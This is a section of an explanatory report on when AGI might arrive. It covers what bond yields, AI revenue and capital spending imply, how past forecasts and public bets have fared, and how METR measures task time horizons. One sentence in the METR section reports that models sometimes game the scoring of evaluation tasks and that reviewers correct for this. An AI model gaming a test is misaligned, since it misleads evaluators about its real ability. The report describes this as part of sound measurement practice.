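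## What interest rates, revenue and investment imply

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong about when AGI will arrive. Markets that trade directly on its arrival are small and slow to correct, so economists have looked for signs of investors' expectations in ordinary prices, especially the interest on long-term government debt.

### Why expected AGI should raise interest rates

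In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that investors who expected AGI soon would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People save partly because they expect to need the money later. They would have little reason to save if they expected to be ten times richer in 2040, and no reason if they expected AI to have killed everyone by then. In both cases, fewer people would want to lend and more would want to borrow, so the real rate would rise. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them while fear of extinction would lower them.

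*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, concerns AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both outcomes are far more drastic than AGI itself. A machine could match people at every desk job while construction, regulation and physical work held growth to 5% for years. The lack of a sharp rise in interest rates is therefore evidence against early AGI only to the extent that AGI would quickly bring explosive growth or disaster.

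The core of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term *ρ* measures impatience, or how much people discount the future simply because it is later, and also rises with the risk that they will not live to see it. The term *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. Economists usually set *θ* between 0.5 and 5.

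Chow and colleagues set *ρ* to 1% and *θ* to 1. With ordinary growth of 1%, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Nobody is certain, and simply putting average growth into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% in four years and stay there, and an 80% chance that it will stay at 1%. On the fast path, people would be about six times richer in ten years, so a dollar repaid then would be worth only about a sixth as much to them. On the slow path it would keep about nine-tenths of its value. Allowing for impatience as well, and compounding continuously, the value today of a dollar repaid in ten years is

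e^(−0.01×10) × [0.8 × e^(−0.01×10) + 0.2 × e^(−(0.01×4 + 0.30×6))] = 0.684

The matching interest rate is −ln(0.684) / 10, or 3.8% a year. The same calculation for other chances and for a thirty-year loan gives these rates:

| Chance that 30% growth starts in four years | Ten-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
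| 100% | 19.4% | 27.1% |

A modest chance of explosive growth would raise the thirty-year interest rate only slightly. After 26 years of such growth, a repaid dollar would be worth almost nothing to the lender, so a 20% chance of it affects the rate like a 20% chance of not being repaid. Spread over thirty years, that adds 0.7 percentage points a year. A 20% chance of extinction would add about the same.

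The ten-year rate is therefore the better gauge of AGI by about 2030, though it cannot be used to detect small probabilities either. If *θ* were 2 instead of 1, the real rate would be 3% even with no chance of explosive growth, which is higher than the table's figure for a 10% chance.

### What bond yields have done

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real rate fairly directly. According to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the thirty-year real yield was −0.44% in November 2021, 1.42% in January 2023 and 2.73% in May 2026. The German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) recorded that it had reached 3.19% by 23 November, with the ten-year real yield at 2.78%.

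This rise has weakened an argument that sceptics used to make. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a thirty-year real yield of 1.6% and called the one-year rate, then 1.2%, "utterly at odds" with AGI within twenty years. The thirty-year yield has since doubled, but it is still not extraordinary. The ten-year real yield was much higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, when hardly anyone expected AGI.

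Halperin made a similar point in a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. He thought interest rates were at their highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what they would be if investors shared the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco. In his view, these rates are evidence against 30% growth in the near future, but would hardly show whether investors expected 5% growth instead of the usual 2% or 3%.

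AI has probably caused some of the recent increase in interest rates, though not mainly because investors expect AGI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily, and lenders wanted higher returns to buy all this debt. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) gives inflation from the war in Iran as another cause. The effect of the companies' borrowing may itself be limited because, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), investors have begun to treat many of these bonds as ordinary corporate debt, which competes less directly with government debt.

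Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to expectations of higher productivity, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. The ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 2026. Applying ING's percentages to that rise attributes about 0.14 points to expectations of faster growth. Under the assumptions in the table, a less than 2% chance of explosive growth would raise the yield by that amount. Certainty that growth will be 0.14 points higher each year would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the yield which of the two investors expect.

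The table is more useful for testing confident forecasts. If runaway progress in AI research led promptly to 30% growth, investors who thought such progress more likely than not, as Kokotajlo does, would demand a ten-year real yield of around 7% or more. Investors who gave it a 10% to 20% chance, as Erdil does, would demand one or two percentage points more than usual, and a large government deficit could easily explain a rise of that size.

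Short-term movements are no easier to explain. Between 9 and 13 November, just after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91%. An earlier *US-Anleihen* (2026) report credited expectations of higher rates from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. About half the rise had disappeared ten days later.

### Yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, averaged the movement of bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared the result with movements around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

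They then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for strong AGI had moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 1% of the time, even after a correction for the number of bonds tested.

This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. Taken literally, their theory would mean that news of faster AI progress made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. More likely, the simple model leaves something out. Andrews and Farboodi mention several possibilities, including that AI will increase tax revenue and so make government debt safer.

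The finding is somewhat fragile. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and dropping certain sets of two or three releases removes the statistical significance. Nvidia's share price showed no consistent reaction, which is odd if investors were learning that AI was arriving faster than expected. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose after the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the direction of the effect depends on which releases one counts.

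In line with the main result, the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points to 5.10% on 15 October 2026, despite two bad inflation reports. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to fear that AI would hurt the economy. People save more when they fear for their jobs, though they should save less if they expect extinction.

### Why investors might be wrong, or rates might not move

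Chow and colleagues thought the low rates of 2023 could mean either that transformative AI was decades away or that investors were badly underestimating it. Perhaps few bond investors have seriously considered that it could arrive soon. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* told them that losing control of AI "is not the event they should be worrying about" and pointed instead to inflation and recession. But investors do not ignore AI altogether. Halperin notes that the stock market fell after a widely read essay from February 2026 imagined AI wiping out white-collar incomes.

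Investors who expect explosive growth can't easily profit from it. They could bet against thirty-year bonds. If the real yield on such a bond with a single final payment rose from 3% to 6%, its price would fall by nearly 60%. But that would require other investors to change their minds, and the bet would cost money every year until they did. If the payoff came only after AGI had made everyone rich, it would come when investors needed money least, and it would be worthless if humanity went extinct. A few well-informed traders may therefore not be enough to correct the price.

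Rates might also stay low even if everyone foresaw AGI. The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who gets richer, but AI's gains could go mostly to people who own shares. People who rely on wages would then expect to become poorer and buy safe bonds as protection. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

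A year earlier, however, Maresca (2025) had found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, households compete to build up wealth because it will determine how much automated labour they control, and this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Because plausible assumptions about ownership can change the direction of the effect, today's yields are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They do make it unlikely that bond investors as a group expect a boom shared by everyone within a few years.

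### Revenue and capital spending

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than would be expected from the bond market. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% for six months. Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised 8,400% for five and a half months, a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's sales times twelve) reached $47 billion in May.

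World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, about 2,500 times that figure. At 85-fold growth a year, Anthropic would reach it in

ln(2,500) / ln(85) ≈ 1.8 years

or early 2028. No company can sell more than the whole world produces, so this growth rate has to collapse within two years whether or not AGI arrives. The extrapolation is useful mainly as a warning against projecting a few exceptional months forward.

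OpenAI's growth may already have stalled. According to Fortune, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. In July, Wiblin had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pass a combined $200 billion by the end of the year. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need more than $150 billion, over three times its May figure. But two months is a short time, and some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to a competitor.

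The revenue does show that customers find the models useful. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so it was not growing by selling below cost. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, also rose by half in the months after coding agents became popular, although newer chips were available.

AI companies are investing on the assumption that demand will keep growing for several more years. Wiblin puts capital spending on AI at about $600 billion in 2026 and estimates that the resulting data centres need to earn about $600 billion a year, because chips wear out or become obsolete. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* gives an estimate of $5 trillion in spending by 2030.

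These sums are enormous for one industry, but $600 billion is only about 0.5% of world GDP, or roughly 1% of what the world pays its workers. AI companies could earn that much by selling tools that make programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff moderately more productive but can't replace most of them. If old chips stay in use for seven or eight years, as some now do, data centres have more time to earn back their cost. Halperin thinks a boom like the late 1990s, with very profitable AI companies but no explosive growth, is entirely plausible.

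AI companies increasingly pay for this construction with debt, and their lenders are not necessarily betting on AGI either. Bondholders receive the same fixed payments whether the borrower builds AGI or just a very good coding assistant, so they care mainly about whether it can repay. Shareholders would gain from AGI, but they can invest even if they think AGI by 2030 is unlikely, because a 10% chance of an immense profit can justify the investment.

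Spending can also directly affect when AGI arrives. If revenue levels off far below $600 billion a year, investors will probably pay for fewer new data centres, and AI companies will have less computing power for research and training. Some forecasting models therefore use revenue as an input.

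## How past forecasts turned out, and the bets still open

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Seven years earlier, he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a machine to beat the champion, and Simon's broader prediction failed when its deadline passed in 1985. Sceptics often cite failures like these as a reason to dismiss today's forecasts.

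In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates resembled those of amateurs. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 researchers, traced that last result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed.

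### What a failed prediction is evidence of

Suppose a forecaster says "within twenty years" whatever the state of the technology. By Bayes' rule, hearing this changes the odds of AGI within twenty years as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(says it, if AGI is near) / P(says it, if AGI is far)

This forecaster says "soon" whether AGI is near or far away, so both probabilities are 1 and the statement doesn't change the odds. It would count against early AGI only if people were more likely to say "soon" when AGI was far away, and the old failures don't establish that.

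Past failures do support a low starting estimate. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats every year since 1956, when the field began, as a failed trial. After 70 failures, it puts the chance of success at 3 in 74, or about 4%, within the next three years, and at 50% within the next 71. But the rule uses no information about AI except that AGI has not arrived, so it would give the same answer if computers had not improved since 1956.

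The record is more useful for checking whether a forecaster's expected wait gets shorter over time. In the researcher surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years in 2023. Kurzweil and Legg have kept roughly the same dates for two decades, so their expected wait has fallen by about a year each year. Neither pattern proves that the dates are right, but both differ from forecasts that always put the date twenty years away.

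Musk's forecasts in 2024 and 2026 both put superhuman AI less than two years away. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, about 20 months away. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, 16 months away. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that Musk quietly moves his dates back and that journalists rarely mention it.

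### Forecasts with scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Language models did much better than participants had expected on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Participants also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

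A good forecaster will sometimes give 10% to something that then happens. The four misses should count for little more than one, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected every score. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been one in 30,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants expected too little of software on tests but too much of expensive equipment that had to be built. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better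 than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had some interest in this conclusion, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype. But several of his own forecasts were also too low.

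Mathematics produced the largest errors. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of that kind until about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July and was still 2035 just before the announcement. Some of the individual predictions behind that forecast were probably out of date, since many forecasters do not keep revising theirs, but nine years is a large error for a forecast that was only days old.

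Some forecasts of AI abilities were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes predictions of nearly 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score at the end of 2025 was around 80%.

| Question | Forecast | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold medal in 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
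| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming-contest test, at end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified at end of 2025 | Near 90% | About 80% | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, public 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
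| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus: 2035 | November 2026 | Zvi |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Benchmark results tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which equal steps of progress are roughly equal steps in the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.7, which is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.8), though the gain looks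 trivial. A rise from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.2.

Forecasts about the wider economy held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. But his median forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high, since OpenAI's sales appear to have stalled.

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, published a similar check in August. In January its author had predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, choosing an easier task (80% likely) and a harder one (20% likely) in each of five areas. If these probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true:

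5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

By 13 August AI had clearly done two of the tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO, where several systems got perfect scores. It could probably also make a cheap visual novel, a simple choose-your-own-adventure game, from a single paragraph of instructions.

The result on the hardest mathematics task, writing a paper fit for a top journal, was ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions, but critics doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough for publication. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

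The blog's author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. That seems fair for mathematics, but milestones in logistics and video arrived only roughly on schedule. The author also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

### Optimistic dates that passed

The optimists do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September the website had settled five prominent predictions, and only the one about an IMO gold medal had come true. The predictions it marked as missed included Musk's for the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. *2025 in AI predictions* also judged Musk's forecast mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make such claims hard to assess.

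The site selects the loudest predictions, which are often the most extreme, and it treats a date missed by months the same as one missed by decades. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but an OpenAI system solved one about nine months after the deadline. The median researcher's date for a similar feat was off by 28 years.

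The fourth failure on the list shows how a forecast about ability can turn into one about jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger counted this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes the career advice, but it doesn't measure how well machines read scans.

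As a rough guide, multiplying the sixteen months in Musk's latest forecast by Todd's estimate of the usual delay, a factor of one to three, gives a date between the end of 2027 and the summer of 2030. However, the factor comes from milestones that were easier to define than "anything digital", and Musk has already missed his previous date by almost a year.

### Wagers on the milestone

The oldest open bet is between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. In 2002 Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil accepted. Each put up $10,000, and the $20,000 will go to a charity the winner chooses. Three judges will each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges will also rank all four by how human they seem, and the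 computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the people.

These conditions are much tougher than those in the popular version of the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a human persona. The five-minute conversations left judges little time to catch contradictions or probe a weakness repeatedly. AI Forecast Ledger lists a pass by 2029 as on track, which seems reasonable. Even so, a win for Kurzweil would not settle whether AGI had arrived.

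Gary Marcus tried to design a broader test after Musk's remark in May 2022 about AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered a $100,000 bet that AI would still be unable to do most of these things in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
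- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together;
- translate any mathematical proof from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three, since three specialised systems would not be general. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa was the first of several people to match the stake, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) publicised the larger offer. Musk never accepted, so no bet exists.

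Marcus offered larger sums after Musk's later forecasts, with the same result. His *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* records that an investor raised his 2024 offer from $1 million to $10 million. In 2026 he again offered $1 million.

Miles Brundage did accept a bet with Marcus, at the end of 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The list includes four of the five tasks from 2022. It omits the fifth, cooking, because neither man wanted the result to depend on robots. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The systems may be partly tailored to particular tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

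The loser gives to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. Ordinarily, someone should take Brundage's side only if they are at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000). But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result affects only who picks the charity. The odds are therefore a weak measure of Brundage's confidence, and Marcus warned readers not to infer his own beliefs from them.

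Some narrower bets have already ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, bet Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and he was right. Yudkowsky had put the chance at only about 16%, and Christiano at 8%. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 about six weeks before the deadline.

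### Marcus's tasks in December 2026

Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and he thought the number might well be zero. On 2 September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, and within days he credited it with one or two.

The case for a higher count is strongest in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

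Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean AGI had arrived. He doubted the method would work as well in other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it depended on Lean and a library of two million lines of formal mathematics, which medicine and business do not have. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else.

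By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates that such projects would take people weeks or months, but notes that the agents' work had flaws.

The table applies this evidence to all eleven tasks from the two lists.

| Task | List | Evidence by December 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | 2022 and 2024 | No test on the bet's terms | Plausible but unproved |
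| Answer searching questions about a new novel | 2022 and 2024 | Models can take in a whole book, but no test on the bet's terms | Probably within reach |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | 2022 | The roboticist Rodney Brooks says no deployed humanoid robot is close to even 1% of human productivity (Marcus) | Not met |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2022 and 2024 | A browser and a compiler, both imperfect (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*) | Large enough, but not reliably bug-free |
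| Turn written proofs into checkable form | 2022 and 2024 | 17 million lines of checked proof (Understanding AI) | Probably met, but the agreed test is outstanding |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts | 2024 | Models still make things up (Marcus) | Not shown |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2024 | Pokémon FireRed finished in about 50 hours, weak results at a harder card game (Planned Obsolescence) | Partly met |
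| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | 2024 | The same problem of invented facts | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | 2024 | Agents' writing is still poor (Planned Obsolescence) | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | No example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | 2024 | The Riemann proof, with extensive guidance (Marcus) | Disputed |

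Marcus's count of "approximately zero" is defensible only if a task doesn't count until AI has passed a formal test of it. One or two seems fairer, and three would be arguable. Proof-checking is the best candidate, although Marcus and Brundage later made the task more specific by requiring the program to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures. Alpöge and Claude produced a new proof directly in Lean, which is harder in most ways but not quite the same task.

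ARC Prize's results with Astra suggest that AI can quickly learn an unfamiliar video game, at least when the game is small and has fixed rules. The results for Slay the Spire, the card game in the table, are less encouraging. Agents using software designed for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty, but none of 21 runs two levels higher.

The discovery task will probably cause the biggest argument. Alpöge says he put Claude on the right track and it far outpaced him near the end. The bet requires "little or no human involvement", but its cost rules allow ten person-weeks of effort. The judges might treat his guidance as preparation or as half of the discovery. They would also have to decide whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize.

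Critics accused Marcus of changing his standards long before his September count. The post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* appeared in February 2025, and a commenter joked that he would one day complain that AI had solved only five of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. AI has since helped to solve two of those problems. But the ten tasks in this bet have stayed essentially the same since 2024, which at least protects both sides from shifting standards.

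A larger flaw in the scoring rule is that AI could match a typical adult at everything and Brundage would still lose the bet. He wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so if it can't write prizewinning books or screenplays, it must do everything else, including Nobel-calibre science. Marcus and Brundage themselves expect ordinary adults to manage only four.

Musk's side of the 2022 offer would have been much easier to win. A single system could meet the requirement through tasks involving films, novels and proofs, without having to cook a meal or hold a job. If Musk had accepted, he would now have a decent chance of winning, but a win would not show that AI could do every cognitive task.

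### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

No AGI forecast has been scored as correct, because no system is generally agreed to be AGI. Some forecasters have predicted benchmarks and revenue well, but they may not be as good at predicting when AGI will arrive. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, though it did not test dates for AGI.

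The tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters' figure now looks much too low, because they badly underestimated AI on the questions that have resolved.

A bet by two researchers with long timelines shows how loosely benchmarks and AGI can be linked. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every MMLU subject and a training run using $1 billion of hardware. Traders in the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* later put the pair's chance of winning at 8%. In 2025, Besiroglu still expected AGI to be about three decades away. He could expect to lose the bet and keep that forecast if he thought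 the main obstacles to AGI lay outside those milestones.

AGI requires many abilities, so it arrives with the last of them:

date of AGI = latest of (date of ability 1, date of ability 2, ...)

Suppose someone expects AI to do advanced mathematics in 2045 and to manage long, messy projects reliably in 2047. If AI can do the mathematics in 2026 instead, their date for AGI should stay at 2047 unless both forecasts rested on the same belief, for example that current methods cannot produce new ideas. This year's uneven progress, in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had documented it planning a child's party, gives some support to treating the two forecasts separately.

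The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals around 2045, and to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2047. They apparently saw research mathematics as one of the last obstacles to AGI, and AI overcame it about two decades early. Their date for AGI needn't move forward by twenty years as well, because other obstacles may take as long as they expected. But anyone who still quotes 2047 needs to say which of the remaining abilities will take until then, and why.

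## Extrapolating measured trends in AI ability

Forecasters can also measure what AI can do now and how quickly it is improving, then extend the trend. Most forecasts of this kind rely on METR's time horizon or on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Neither measures AGI directly, so a forecaster has to decide what score would count as AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

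METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR drops failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

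METR then puts a model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring and correct the results. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives 50%. The term *β* measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

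GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These are about 2.5 doublings apart, which makes *β* about 0.56. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be roughly 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

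The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR excludes long jobs that people could split into independent pieces. For example, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task when each fix reveals a new problem.

### Why the horizon keeps doubling

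METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that could produce such a trend. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model has a chance *ε* of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − *ε*)^*n*, so the longest task the model completes with probability *q* has roughly

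n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 of them. If its error rate falls to 0.5%, it can manage 138. Error rates tend to fall steadily as developers multiply the computing power used in training, and a steadily falling error rate makes the horizon grow exponentially. This would also explain how agents became useful so quickly in late 2025 without any obvious breakthrough.

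But the mechanism is too simple. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses two possible reasons. An agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty. Either would fit the decline in success with task length, so telling them apart requires repeated runs on the same tasks. METR's repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks are at least part of the reason. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

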